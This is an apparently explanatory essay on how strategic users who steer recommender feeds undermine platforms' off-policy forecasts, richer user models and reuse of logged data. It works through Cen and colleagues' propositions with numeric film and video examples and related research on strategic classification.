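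This user likes eight of the A films and seven of the B films, so no user model fits her. The platform's belief about her depends on where she clicks. The "likes A" model gives a click in B zero probability, so a single such click rules it out, and a click in A rules out "likes B". If she clicks in both classes, only "likes all" remains. If she never clicks in B, each B film she ignores multiplies the odds of "likes A" against "likes all" by five, because "likes A" gives that response probability 1 and "likes all" gives it 0.2. Her responses to A films don't affect these odds, because both models give those responses the same probabilities.

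Cen and colleagues state the general result in Proposition 5.1. If every film has some chance of appearing and the user clicks on anything, the belief settles on "likes A" when she never clicks on anything in B, on "likes B" when she never clicks on anything in A, and on "likes all" otherwise.

A naive user clicks on every film she likes. The platform concludes that she likes everything and recommends all 20 films equally often, so she clicks 15/20 = 0.75 times per recommendation. A strategic user compares that with what she would get by clicking in only one class:

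- **Only the liked A films:** 0.05 × 8/20 + 0.95 × 8/10 = 0.78
- **Only the liked B films:** 0.05 × 7/20 + 0.95 × 7/10 = 0.68

She therefore clicks only on films in A. When B films come up at random, she skips even the ones she would have enjoyed. As a result, nearly all of her recommendations come from A, the class that suits her better.

Proposition 5.2 concerns a user who likes a larger share of one class of films than of the other. If the platform recommends at random less than 12.5 percent of the time, she does better by strategizing than by behaving naively, unless all the films she likes fall in one class.

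By Proposition 5.3, the platform never earns less from a strategic user of this recommender than from a naive one. The platform's payoff is the number of clicks. A naive user clicks only on films she likes, so her payoff equals the platform's. A strategic user's payoff is at least as high as a naive user's and can't exceed her number of clicks, so she clicks at least as much as a naive user. In the example, the platform gets 0.78 from a strategic user and 0.75 from a naive one.

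### A filter that looks worse than it is

The platform now considers a filter against content it judges toxic. The filter gives the eight A films she likes and the three B films she dislikes a tenth of their previous weight, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. The platform believes she likes A, so the filter would change her feed as follows.

| Films | Number | Share of feed now | After the cut | After rescaling |
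|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, liked | 8 | 0.780 | 0.078 | 0.268 |
| A, disliked | 2 | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.670 |
| B, liked | 7 | 0.0175 | 0.0175 | 0.060 |
| B, disliked | 3 | 0.0075 | 0.00075 | 0.003 |
| All | 20 | 1 | 0.29125 | 1 |

The platform can forecast her clicks with its user model. Under "likes A", she clicks on 80 percent of A films, which would make up about 0.937 of the feed (0.268 + 0.670, with a small difference due to rounding). Her forecast click rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.937 = 0.75, slightly below the present 0.78.

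The platform can also forecast by reweighting her clicks film by film. All her logged clicks are on the eight A films she likes. The new algorithm would show these about a third as often (0.268/0.78 = 0.343), so each click gets a weight of 0.343. The forecast is 0.78 × 0.343 = 0.27. By either method, the platform would reject the filter.

Once the filter is running, however, the user compares her options again. If she kept clicking only in A, she would indeed get 0.27. If she clicked only in B, the platform would conclude that she likes B, and each B film would start with a chance of 0.0975 and each A film with 0.0025. After the filter's cuts, the seven B films she likes would have a total weight of 7 × 0.0975 = 0.6825, and the other films 3 × 0.00975 + 2 × 0.0025 + 8 × 0.00025 = 0.03625. The B films she likes would then fill 0.6825/0.71875 = 0.95 of her feed. She switches to B, and the platform's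 clicks rise from 0.78 to 0.95.

The platform classifies a naive user as "likes all" and shows her each film with probability 0.05. The filter reduces eleven of these probabilities to 0.005, so the total weight is 11 × 0.005 + 9 × 0.05 = 0.505. The films she likes have a weight of 8 × 0.005 + 7 × 0.05 = 0.39. Reweighting gives a forecast of 0.39/0.505 = 0.77, which matches the true figure because she keeps clicking on every film she likes.

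| Clicks per recommendation | Strategic user | Naive user |
|---|---|---|
| Present algorithm | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Present algorithm, according to the user model | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Filter, forecast by the user model | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Filter, forecast by reweighting | 0.27 | 0.77 |
| Filter, true figure | 0.95 | 0.77 |

A platform that tested its user models against current behaviour would trust the wrong one. The "likes A" model predicts the strategic user's clicks exactly (0.8 × 0.975 = 0.78), while the "likes all" model overstates the naive user's by 0.05. But only the naive user's log gives the right forecast after reweighting.

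### Why more data does not help

Reweighting would be the better method if the user's behaviour stayed the same. The figure of 0.27 is exactly what the platform would get from a user who kept clicking only in A. The user model's forecast is closer to the truth only because the model cannot distinguish the A films she likes from those she dislikes, so it misses most of the filter's effect on those films.

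Random recommendations are the usual protection against a biased log, and the example already includes them. On average, one in 40 recommendations is a B film shown at random. After 4,000 recommendations, the log holds about 100 showings of B films. The user likes about 70 of these films but has ignored them all, because she can't tell which recommendations are random and would lose the feed she wants if she clicked on any B film. As the log grows, the platform becomes more certain that she dislikes those films.

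Even a few strategic users can mislead a platform that adds up clicks over everyone. The filter raises clicks for both the strategic user and the naive user described above. But if more than about 4 percent of the platform's users behave like the strategic one and the rest like the naive one, the reweighted forecast falls below the current figure, and the platform would drop a filter that would have helped. The threshold is so low because the filter raises the figure for naive users only from 0.75 to 0.77, so large forecast errors for a few strategic users outweigh that gain.

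*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a study of advertising systems, already called for experiments that reveal how users respond to changes in ad quality. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) still describes people's reactions to a new rule as "largely overlooked" in work on off-policy evaluation. It proposes a corrected estimator for settings like strategic classification, where a forecast that ignores these reactions evaluates the new rule on the wrong population.

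### How much the example depends on its details

The example is an instance of Proposition 5.4. Under this proposition, for any division of the films into two classes of at least four, there are user tastes, a click rate, a share of random recommendations and a filter for which the platform predicts its present payoff correctly and predicts that the filter will lower it, although the filter would raise it. In the proof, Cen and colleagues choose a user who likes three quarters of class A and half of class B, and a filter that acts on the liked A films and the disliked B films. They then make the filter very severe and random recommendations very rare, which pushes the true payoff towards 1. They also apply the filter to the random and the personalised recommendations separately. In the example, that would change the forecasts to 0.77 and 0.28 and leave the true figure at 0.95.

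Because the user models give some responses zero probability, the strategic user's past clicks in A have ruled out "likes B". She can reach 0.95 only if the platform starts learning from scratch when it launches the filter, or if she opens a new account. If the platform keeps its old belief, her best option is to click on everything she likes, and the platform gets 0.77. The filter then lowers clicks very slightly, and the user model's forecast of 0.75 is nearly right by luck. Reweighting is still wrong by 0.5. In the general theory, every model gives every response some probability, so a user can eventually reverse what the platform learned from her history.

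The zeros also make her ignore every B film. If "likes A" instead allowed a click rate of 1 percent in B, she could click on two of her seven B films every time and still pass for someone who likes A. Her log would not show that she likes the other five.

The size of the error depends on the strength of the filter. The table below varies the weight that the filter leaves on the eleven films, assuming that the platform learns afresh and forecasts by reweighting the strategic user's current clicks.

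| Weight left by the filter | Forecast | True figure | Where she then clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.76 | Liked films in A |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.75 | All liked films |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.81 | Liked films in B |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.95 | Liked films in B |

Her behaviour changes abruptly when the weight falls below about 0.85 and again below about 0.70, but the number of clicks does not jump at either point. She switches strategies only when both give her the same payoff, and since she never clicks on a film she dislikes, the platform's payoff equals hers. In this recommender, a slight change to the algorithm therefore produces only a slight forecast error. The 0.1 filter makes the forecast so inaccurate because it replaces about half of her feed.

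### Large errors from nearly identical algorithms

Under Proposition 6.13, even a slight change can ruin the forecast on other platforms. The proposition assumes the platform has a very fine set of user models, so the error can't be attributed to a crude set. For each item, the platform lays a grid over all possible response probabilities, fine enough that any true set of probabilities lies within $\varepsilon$ of a grid point. Its hypothesis class contains every combination of grid points across items. Cen and colleagues call this an $\varepsilon$-net.

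They measure the distance between two algorithms, $d_{\mathcal P}(p,p_{CF})$, by the largest total variation distance between their recommendations under any belief. A distance of 0.01 means that, whatever the platform believes, the two algorithms agree on at least 99 percent of the probability they assign to items. For any $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ above zero, however small, and a sufficiently fine grid, the proposition says that there exist a user payoff and an algorithm $p_{CF}$ within $\varepsilon_0$ of $p$ for which

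$$\big|\hat V(p_{CF},\mu)-\bar V^*(p_{CF})\big|\;\ge\;\sqrt{\zeta^2-4(\beta-\alpha)}-\varepsilon_1$$

Here $\hat V(p_{CF},\mu)$ is the forecast from any belief $\mu$ on which the platform may have settled under $p$, and $\bar V^*(p_{CF})$ is the payoff the platform would actually get from the strategic user. All payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The number $\zeta$ is the largest difference in the platform's average payoff between two user models, when the platform holds the correct model in each case. The variance of the platform's payoff lies between $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all beliefs and user strategies. If the variance hardly changes, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal and the error can be almost as large as $\zeta$. The proposition also requires that every item can appear under every belief, and that some small change to any feed alters the platform's payoff.

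The proof works because a strategic user's best response can change abruptly. Cen and colleagues give the user the payoff $U=(V-c)^2$, where $V$ is the platform's payoff and $c$ is a constant, so she does best when $V$ is either very high or very low. They choose $c$ so that her best high-$V$ strategy and her best low-$V$ strategy give her the same payoff. A tiny change to the algorithm then makes her prefer one or the other, and $V$ jumps between the two extremes.

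For instance, suppose the platform earns 0, 0.5 or 1 from showing an item, whatever the user does with it, and her responses determine which of two feeds it shows her. In the rich feed, the platform earns 1 from 51 percent of the items and 0.5 from the rest. In the poor feed, it earns 0.5 from half the items and nothing from the other half. With $c=0.5$, she gets 0.25 from each item that earns the platform 0 or 1 and nothing from the others. She averages 0.1275 per item on the rich feed and 0.125 on the poor one, so she steers towards the rich feed and the platform earns an average of 0.755 per item.

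The new algorithm leaves the rich feed as it is and raises the share of worthless items in the poor feed from 50 to 52 percent. The platform forecasts 0.755 again, since the feed she sees would not change. But the poor feed now gives her 0.13, so she switches, and the platform earns 0.24.

### What the choice of user payoffs means

Few people care how much a platform earns from them, and fewer would want it to earn either a lot or almost nothing. The proposition shows only that, for a suitable platform, some user defeats the forecast. It doesn't show that ordinary users do, or how often.

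The bound is also uninformative for some very common platforms. If the platform earns a fixed amount per click, its payoff has a variance of 0 with a user who always clicks and 0.25 with one who clicks half the time. Then $4(\beta-\alpha)$ is 1, and since $\zeta$ can't be greater than 1, the bound doesn't rule out zero error. More generally, suppose two strategies earn the platform different average amounts on the same feed. If a user mixes them equally, the variance of the platform's payoff is the average of the two strategies' variances plus a quarter of the squared difference between those amounts. So the bound is informative only when changing the feed can alter the platform's earnings by more than changing the user's responses to one feed can.

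A jump can also occur with a less odd user. The 20-film recommender has no jump because the platform and the user count the same clicks. Suppose instead that the platform earns 1 from a click on an A film and 0.2 from a click on a B film, perhaps because A films carry more expensive advertising, while the user's payoffs stay the same. The platform already runs the filter with a weight of 0.86 and considers lowering it to 0.84, which would change fewer than one recommendation in a hundred.

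At 0.86 she clicks only on A films, and the platform earns 0.75 per recommendation. The reweighted forecast for 0.84 is also 0.75. But at 0.84 she does slightly better by clicking on every film she likes, so the platform concludes that she likes everything and fills half of her unfiltered slots with B films. Its earnings fall to 0.45, whether or not it starts learning afresh.

Her own gain from switching is a quarter of a click per hundred recommendations, which hardly anyone would notice. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, criticise a similar assumption in models of people who face a single decision. If everyone knew a cutoff exactly and responded optimally, people would either move exactly to it or not move at all, so their scores would bunch there. American credit scores from 2003 show no such bunching, although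 lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best loans. Restaurant ratings on Yelp also don't bunch noticeably at the points where the site rounds to the next half star. The survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) describes this mismatch as a "micro-macro tension".

Jagadeesan and colleagues suggest a model in which each person responds optimally to a slightly wrong version of the rule, so the population's behaviour changes smoothly when the rule does. Something similar probably holds for feeds, where users know the algorithm only roughly and switch behaviour at different points. A small change would then make only a few users switch, and the error in the platform's total would be small. This does not help with a large change such as the 0.1 filter. The filter is worth so much to the strategic user that she would want to switch even if she knew the algorithm only roughly.

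Sharp jumps are more likely where people know a rule exactly and can control the outcome. Scores on New York's high school exit exams bunched above the cutoffs until reforms in 2012, because teachers could raise a pupil's mark while grading. Uber's rule of five acceptances in ten requests was similarly exact. If Uber had used its logs to forecast the effect of requiring six, the forecast could have been badly wrong, because drivers accepting exactly five would have had a reason to change at once.

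### A guarantee for naive users

When users are naive, the error has an upper limit. Proposition 6.15 uses the same $\varepsilon$-net and assumes that the new algorithm is smooth, meaning that similar beliefs lead to similar feeds. If two beliefs predict responses that differ by at most some amount on every item, the feeds differ by at most $L$ times that amount, where $L$ is the smoothness constant. With $|\mathcal B|$ possible responses, the forecast then satisfies

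$$\big|\hat V(p_{CF},\mu)-\bar V_{BR}(p_{CF})\big|\;\le\;(2L+1)\sqrt{|\mathcal B|\,\varepsilon}$$

for every belief $\mu$ on which the platform may settle, where $\bar V_{BR}$ is the true payoff with a naive user.

The proof uses the fact that the platform's belief settles on the models with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the user's behaviour. With a fine enough grid, these models lie within $\sqrt{|\mathcal B|\varepsilon}$ of her true response probabilities for every item, so predicting her responses to a given feed adds an error of at most that size. The platform's belief under the new algorithm may settle slightly away from its present one, but both are within $\sqrt{|\mathcal B|\varepsilon}$ of the truth. By smoothness, the resulting feeds differ by at most $2L\sqrt{|\mathcal B|\varepsilon}$.

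None of this carries over to a strategic user, whose response probabilities are themselves different under the new algorithm. A finer grid would only describe her present behaviour more precisely. (Nor is a larger set of user models always better for the platform, since it also changes what she can gain by strategizing.)

With two responses, click and ignore, and $L=1$, the bound is $3\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$. For an error of at most 0.1, $\varepsilon$ must be about 0.00056, or one part in 1,800. Cen and colleagues estimate the number of models in the class as $(1/\varepsilon)^{|\mathcal B||\mathcal Z|}$, where $|\mathcal Z|$ is the number of items. For 20 films that is $1800^{40}$, or roughly $10^{130}$. This overcounts, because the probability of ignoring a film follows from the probability of clicking on it, but even one number per film gives about $10^{65}$ models.

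A platform would not have to store them all. If its initial belief treats the films as independent, a click on one film changes only the platform's belief about that film. The platform can then keep 1,800 weights for each film, or 36,000 in total, which amounts to estimating each click rate separately.

Collecting enough data is a bigger obstacle. To measure a click rate near one half with a standard error of 0.00056, the platform would have to show one person the same film about 800,000 times. The bound is very loose, though. About 25 showings give a standard error of 0.1 for a single film, and the average over many films is more accurate. The naive user in the example always responds to a film the same way, so one showing of each film would be enough.

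The value of Proposition 6.15 is therefore mostly qualitative. With naive users, a platform can make its forecasts as accurate as it likes by modelling people more finely and collecting more data, and it can reuse its old logs to test new ideas. The proposition covers the belief the platform eventually reaches, but not how long that takes. Like the rest of the game, it leaves out boredom and mood, so it may not hold even for people who aren't trying to steer an algorithm.

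Real catalogues are much larger than 20 films, so platforms need to collect data efficiently. Douglas and colleagues simulated an algorithm that recommends only the best ten of 10,000 items. A log of 1,000 recommendations drawn from the ten items with the highest estimated appeal gave as accurate a forecast as 100,000 drawn evenly from the whole catalogue. This hundredfold reduction in data is useful if the estimates of appeal come from users who respond only to the content. For the strategic user in the film example, a selection based on those estimates would leave out all seven of the B films she likes, so the platform would stop collecting data on the films that would make its new filter a success.

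## Training richer user models

A platform whose user models predict badly will usually want to add better ones. If behaviour is fixed, expanding the hypothesis class can't make the best fit worse, because the larger class still contains every model in the smaller one. With little data, the platform may pick a model that only fits chance patterns in its sample, but more data removes that problem.

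Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that a larger model class can leave the learner worse off when people respond strategically, even with unlimited data. The larger class still fits any given log of user behaviour at least as well, but strategic users choose their behaviour based on the platform's models, so adding a model can change what goes into the log.

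### A better fit and a worse feed

Cen and colleagues show this with their film recommender in Proposition 5.5. The 20 films, algorithm and payoffs are the same as in the forecasting example, but the models "likes A", "likes B" and "likes all" predict a click rate of 0.95 instead of 0.8. The user now likes five of the ten A films and one of the ten B films.

If she clicks on every film she likes, she sees all 20 equally often and gets 6/20 = 0.30 per recommendation. If she ignores the B film, the platform concludes that she likes A, and she gets 0.05 × 5/20 + 0.95 × 5/10 = 0.49. So she hides her taste for the B film.

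"Likes A" fits her clicks badly, because it predicts clicks on 95 percent of A films and she clicks on half. Suppose the platform adds a fourth model, "likes half", with a click rate of 0.5 for every film. A standard measure of fit is the average negative log probability that a model gave to each response, so lower is better. On her present feed, "likes A" scores 1.49 and "likes half" scores 0.69. On a feed split evenly between the classes, "likes half" still fits better, at 0.69 against 0.76. A test on logged data would favour the new model, and Bayes' rule moves the platform's belief to it.

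Because "likes half" treats all films alike, the platform now shows her all 20 equally often. She can still pass for someone who likes A if she clicks on more than about 78 percent of the A films it shows her, but then she has to click more than half the time on the A films she dislikes.

| Her clicks | Her payoff with three models | Her payoff with "likes half" added |
|---|---|---|
| Every film she likes | 0.30 | 0.30 |
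| Only the A films she likes | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| 78 percent of A films | 0.22 | 0.22 |

Her best option is now to click on every film she likes, and the platform's clicks fall from 0.49 to 0.30 per recommendation. Under Proposition 5.5, an example like this exists for any division of the films into two classes. The proof uses the same kind of user, who likes half of one class and a single film in the other. (The printed proof asks for a new model with a higher click rate than the old ones, but the argument needs a lower one.)

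A new model does this damage when it predicts her clicks better but chooses films worse. If the platform instead added a model that predicts clicks on exactly the five A films she has been clicking on, her payoff and the platform's would both rise to 0.96, although she would still hide the B film. The score for fit doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of model.

### The general result

Proposition 6.14 extends this beyond film recommenders. It assumes that the platform has a single favourite response to each item, and that a larger hypothesis class never lowers the platform's payoff when the user's strategy is fixed. Under these assumptions, there is a user payoff and a pair of nested hypothesis classes for which the platform's payoff is strictly lower with the larger class, even when the best outcome under the larger class is compared with the worst under the smaller.

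In the proof, the same responses benefit the user and the platform, but the user also cares a great deal about which items she sees. The smaller class contains one model, which happens to produce a feed she loves, so she behaves naively. The larger class adds the model that best fits her naive behaviour, which produces a feed she likes much less. To keep the old feed, she has to depart from her naive behaviour, and every departure leaves the platform worse off.

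The cat example works the same way. Suppose the platform has only the "occasional" model, so cat clips fill 40 percent of every feed. The viewer watches everything and gets 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.80. The platform then adds the "fan" model, which is a far better fit for someone who watches everything. If she kept watching everything, the platform would take her for a fan and she would get 0.60. To avoid this, she watches just under 64 percent of the cat clips and gets 0.73. The share of all clips that she watches drops from 100 to 86 percent.

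Cen and colleagues call the example in their proof "rather contrived" but consider the principle general. A user may benefit from the platform's errors about her, and a more accurate model removes that benefit. The proposition doesn't show how often this happens on real platforms.

### Who commits first

According to Handina and Mazumdar, a larger model class can't hurt a learner that commits to one model before people respond, because it can still choose the model it would have chosen from the smaller class, and people will respond in the same way. A learner that fits its model to whatever people have done lacks this protection. The platform of Cen and colleagues moves first, but it commits only to a class and a learning rule, so the user's behaviour then determines which model it learns.

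In strategic classification, the learner usually commits to a rule first, so flexible models are safe, but they help less than usual. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (Trachtenberg and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that neural networks, which can normally approximate any decision rule, lose this ability when people can alter their features. Suppose a qualified applicant scores slightly below one unqualified applicant and slightly above another. Any accepted score she can reach is also within reach of at least one of them, so no rule can accept her and reject both. In simulations, the best flexible rule still did much better than the best linear one when the two classes overlapped heavily.

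Handina and Mazumdar also describe people who object to a model's use of certain features and submit random data for as long as the model uses them. Suppose that, in a task with two possible answers, a model with those features errs on 5 percent of honest data and a model without them errs on 10 percent. If more than one person in nine submits random data, the richer model has the higher error rate, because it gets about half of the random answers wrong.

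### The guarantee for naive users is weaker than it looks

Under Proposition 6.16, the counterpart for naive users, enlarging the hypothesis class never lowers the platform's payoff. The proof is one line because Assumption 6.6 already requires this for every fixed strategy, and a naive user's strategy is fixed. The evaluation bound in Proposition 6.15 is more informative because Cen and colleagues derive it from the fineness of the grid and the smoothness of the algorithm.

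The assumption is also demanding, because the platform chooses models by fit but earns money from clicks, so a better fit to behaviour may not raise its payoff. The film recommender violates the assumption when a naive user likes five A films and no B films. Her sincere clicks are the same as the strategic user's feigned ones, so adding "likes half" cuts the platform's clicks from 0.49 to 0.25. Naive behaviour makes forecasts more reliable, but a richer model can still lower the platform's payoff.

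### Reusing the data elsewhere

Companies also use logs to train other algorithms and products. Suppose the film service plans a weekly email that recommends one B film, and trains it on the log of the user from the forecasting example, who likes seven of the ten B films but never clicks on any. If she were naive and clicked on the films she likes, the company could use her log to choose one of them every week. Because she is strategic, all ten films have a click rate of zero in her log, so the company has to pick at random and is right 70 percent of the time. It may not start the email at all, because it would predict from her log that she would never click. Yet if the email has no effect on her feed, she has no reason to hide what she likes when she responds to it.

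The errors also affect other people when a recommender uses some users' data to predict the tastes of others. Suppose everyone in a group likes a B film, but half of them ignore it to protect their feeds. Its click rate is 50 percent, so it ranks below a film that 60 percent of the group like and click on. The recommender then shows a newcomer with the same tastes the film that fewer of them like first.

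In the model in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, some users misreport their ratings to promote content they want others to see, and no user ends up worse off. But those ratings still mislead anyone who wants to know what the users themselves enjoy.

### From likes to viewing time

When a platform switches from likes to viewing time, as Cen and colleagues imagine Facebook doing, the new data is free of gaming only as long as users think the platform ignores viewing time.

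In the cat example, the platform first applies the same two user models to likes. The viewer watches everything but likes just under 64 percent of the cat clips. The platform then counts viewing instead of likes, and she finds out some time later.

| Signal the platform uses | Her payoff | Share of clips she watches |
|---|---|---|
| Likes | 0.80 | 100% |
| Viewing, before she finds out | 0.60 | 100% |
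| Viewing, after she finds out | 0.73 | 86% |

Until she finds out, the platform gets an accurate record of her viewing, and she gets a feed she likes less. Once she knows, she and the platform are both worse off than when it counted likes. A recommender trained on the earlier viewing data will also misinterpret her skips, which used to mean that she didn't want the clip and may now mean that she wants fewer like it.

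The best argument for the switch is that viewing time is harder to fake. People can withhold a like without effort, but skipping a clip means missing something they would enjoy, so fewer people should do it. The evidence is mixed. In the survey that compared people with their digital twins, fewer Netflix users steered through implicit signals than through thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but on TikTok both kinds of steering were about equally common. The music experiment found only weak changes in dwell time. Cen and colleagues also cite studies of TikTok users who changed how they scrolled after learning that the app uses scrolling to choose their videos.

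### What errors in the signal do to recommendations

Haupt (2025), in *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion*, studies what happens when a platform measures tastes with error. The model has a majority and a minority, each of which likes one kind of content. The algorithm aims to give everyone what they like, but it sees only a noisy signal of each person's taste, with errors that are random rather than deliberate.

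Suppose the minority is 20 percent of users. Minority users' signals centre on 0, majority users' signals centre on 1, and both have the same standard deviation. Haupt's formula for the best cutoff between the two gives these results:

| Standard deviation of the signal | Minority users who get what they like | Majority users who get what they like | Minority content as a share of all recommendations |
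|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 95% | 99% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 95% | 16% |
| 1 | 19% | 97% | 6% |

As the signal gets noisier, the algorithm relies more on the fact that most people belong to the majority. This gives users as a whole the best result the signal allows, and doesn't reflect a bias against the minority. Haupt proves that when errors are symmetric between the two groups, minority content's share is no larger than the minority's share of the population.

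Strategic errors are unlikely to be symmetric. Someone whose tastes fit none of the platform's standard types has more reason to pose as one of them, as the film user does when she hides the B film. If a third of the minority posed as majority users and the signal were otherwise perfect, minority content would fall from 20 to 13 percent of recommendations.

Haupt shows that without symmetry, minority content can take any share from zero to twice the minority's share of the population. Suppose some majority users send the minority's signal, perhaps to add variety to their feeds. As long as they don't outnumber the minority, the best guess about anyone who sends that signal is still "minority", and minority content can rise to 40 percent. If they outnumber the minority even slightly, the best guess becomes "majority" and nobody gets minority content.

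In Haupt's model, each person likes only one kind of content and does best by signalling honestly, so the model can't show whether people gain by sending false signals. On a real platform, people who send them may well get a better feed. The loss then falls on people who send the same signals sincerely and on anyone who later uses the data to judge demand for minority content.

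## Deciding whether strategic behaviour should be discouraged

Strategic users spoil forecasts, new models and reused data, but these problems arise only when a platform changes something or uses its data elsewhere. A platform that keeps its algorithm unchanged may do better with strategic users than with naive ones. In the film recommender, strategizing raised clicks from 0.75 to 0.78 per recommendation.

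The gain comes from information. In the cat example, neither of the platform's two user models describes the viewer. When she skips just over a third of the cat clips, she misreports her opinion of each clip she skips. But she also truthfully conveys that she enjoys cat clips and wants fewer of them, which the platform's models cannot express.

### When steering raises the platform's payoff

Cen and colleagues state a condition for this in Proposition 6.9. Write $\bar U(\mu,q)$ for the user's average payoff, after the cost of effort, when the platform holds belief $\mu$ and she plays strategy $q$, and $\bar V(\mu,q)$ for the platform's payoff. Let $S(q)$ be the set of user models on which the belief may settle if she plays $q$, and $\Delta(S(q))$ the beliefs that put all their weight on those models. The platform's long-run payoff in the worst case is then $\tilde V(q)=\min_{\mu\in\Delta(S(q))}\bar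 V(\mu,q)$. If the user has a single best response to every item, strategization raises this payoff whenever

$$\tilde V\Big(\arg\max_q\min_{\mu\in\Delta(S(q))}\bar U(\mu,q)\Big)\;>\;\tilde V\Big(\arg\max_q\min_{\mu\in\Delta(\hat{\mathcal Q})}\bar U(\mu,q)\Big)$$

A strategic user plans for the worst belief that her own behaviour would not rule out. A user who plans for the worst of all beliefs over the hypothesis class, including those her behaviour would rule out, behaves naively. The naive response is the best one to every item on any feed, so a user who thinks she can't influence the feed has no reason to depart from it.

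The inequality therefore compares the platform's payoff from a strategic user with its payoff from a naive one, which makes the proposition little more than a restatement of the question. It does show that the strategic user, unlike the naive one, takes account of how her behaviour limits what the platform can believe, which is why Cen and colleagues call strategization a form of coordination.

They say the condition holds when the two payoffs are sufficiently aligned. The feed the user steers towards must be worth more to the platform than the one she would otherwise get, even after subtracting the value of the responses she withholds to get it. Two corollaries describe cases where this is certain to hold, or where the platform at least can't lose.

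Corollary 6.10 covers the case where the user and the platform have identical payoffs, $U=V$. A strategic user does at least as well as a naive one, because she could always have behaved naively. The platform gets the same payoff without her effort subtracted, so it also does at least as well as it would with a naive user.

Corollary 6.11 covers payoffs that are only partly aligned. The platform earns $V=g(B)$, which depends only on the response, and the user gets $U=g(B)\,f(Z)$, where $f(Z)$ is 1 for items she likes and −1 for items she dislikes. The film recommender fits this pattern, with $g=1$ when the user clicks on a film and $g=0$ when she ignores it.

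As printed, the corollary puts no restriction on $g$, but it needs one. Suppose the platform earns 1 from a click and 0.5 from an item that the user ignores, because it has still shown her an advertisement. Half of her naive feed consists of items she dislikes, so she gets 0.25 per item and the platform gets 0.75. To get a feed of only items she likes, she must click on just one in five of them, which gives both her and the platform 0.6 per item. She therefore does better by steering her feed, but the platform does worse. The corollary holds if the least valuable response is worth nothing to the platform, as in the film recommender.

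The restriction on $f$ matters as well, because most people like some things more than others. The viewer in the cat example gets 0.5 from a watched cat clip and 1 from any other. Whether the platform benefits from her steering depends on how it earns its money:

| What the platform earns | From a naive viewer | From a strategic viewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 per cat clip watched, 1 per other clip | 0.60 | 0.73 |
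| 1 per clip watched, whatever it is | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| Nothing per cat clip, 1 per other clip | 0.20 | 0.60 |

In the first row the payoffs are identical, so Corollary 6.10 applies. In the second row the condition fails. The viewer skips clips that would have earned the platform money, and the videos she gets instead are worth no more to it than cat clips. The platform gains from her steering if a watched cat clip earns it less than about 73 percent of what another clip does. It can therefore gain even when its payoffs differ a fair amount from hers, but a service that sells the same advertisement before every clip does not.

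### Steering as self-defence

The viewer's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.73 in every row of that table, before counting her effort. A platform paid by the view would like her to stop steering, but she has no reason to. When a platform's aims differ from its users', steering is one of the few ways users can get something closer to what they want. An Uber driver who took a poor trip in 2021 to keep seeing fares was protecting his income from a rule that served the company.

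Some models start from the user's side. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) reverses the order of moves in Cen and colleagues' game, so the user first commits to a pattern of engagement, and the algorithm observes it and responds. The user has inconsistent preferences, and her deliberate side, which psychologists call system 2, makes the commitment. Users in this model know what rewards them but can't reach the right content without the algorithm's help.

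Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, study people who want to avoid being changed by their feeds. Each person starts with an innate opinion between −1 and 1, perhaps on a political issue. At each step the platform recommends an item with a position on the same scale. If the person clicks, her new opinion is a weighted average of her innate opinion, the opinions of people around her and the item's position. If she ignores the item, only the first two count.

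A passive user in this model clicks with a fixed probability. A reactive user checks after each step whether her opinion has moved further from its starting point than she will tolerate. If it has, she divides her probability of clicking by a fixed number greater than one. By Proposition 2, if clicking on everything would eventually move her opinion past that limit, her probability of clicking falls to zero.

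For example, suppose the innate opinion has a weight of 0.4, other people 0.1 and the item 0.5, as in one of the simulations. Everyone starts at −1 and the platform always recommends an item at 1. People who click on everything end up at about 0.11, on the other side of zero. A reactive user who has stopped clicking settles at about −0.78. She doesn't get all the way back to −1 because the people around her, who still click, influence her.

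The user's payoff is $w$ times the share of items she clicks on, minus $1-w$ times the distance between her final and innate opinions. With these numbers, she would rather react than click on everything if $w$ is below about 0.47. The platform, which earns only from clicks, then loses all of hers.

Her withdrawal is complete partly because the rule lets her probability of clicking fall but never recover. Someone whose opinion had returned nearly to where it began might well start clicking again. The result also concerns a single reactive user among passive ones, and assumes that she does not influence them.

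Under Cen and colleagues' definition, this user isn't strategizing, because she ignores items to protect her opinion, not to change her feed. Her behaviour still isn't exogenous, because her clicks depend on what the algorithm has shown her before. A platform that reads her log will probably conclude that she has lost interest in the subject.

Mollabagher and Naghizadeh simulate one alternative to repeating the same item, but they don't derive the platform's best reply. In the simulation, the platform tries a random item every fifth step and otherwise repeats the item with the highest click rate so far. Sometimes it finds an item closer to the user's opinion, and she then reduces her clicking less often.

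Their formulas point to a better reply for the platform. With the weights above, if everyone always clicks, an item at distance $d$ from the innate opinion eventually moves people by about $0.56d$. If the reactive user tolerates a shift of up to 0.3, a platform that keeps its items within 0.54 of her innate opinion of −1 never triggers her defence, so she keeps clicking. A platform that earns only from clicks loses nothing, because a passive user in the model clicks just as readily on a nearby item. A platform paid to move opinions has to choose between moving hers further and keeping her clicks. Her defence therefore limits how far a platform can profitably push her, provided the platform understands why she stopped clicking.

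### Groups that change what others see

Some users try to steer an algorithm on behalf of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* cites users who organised to engage with posts by Black creators and books by marginalised authors because they believed TikTok's algorithm was suppressing this content. The paper models such a group and examines when it succeeds.

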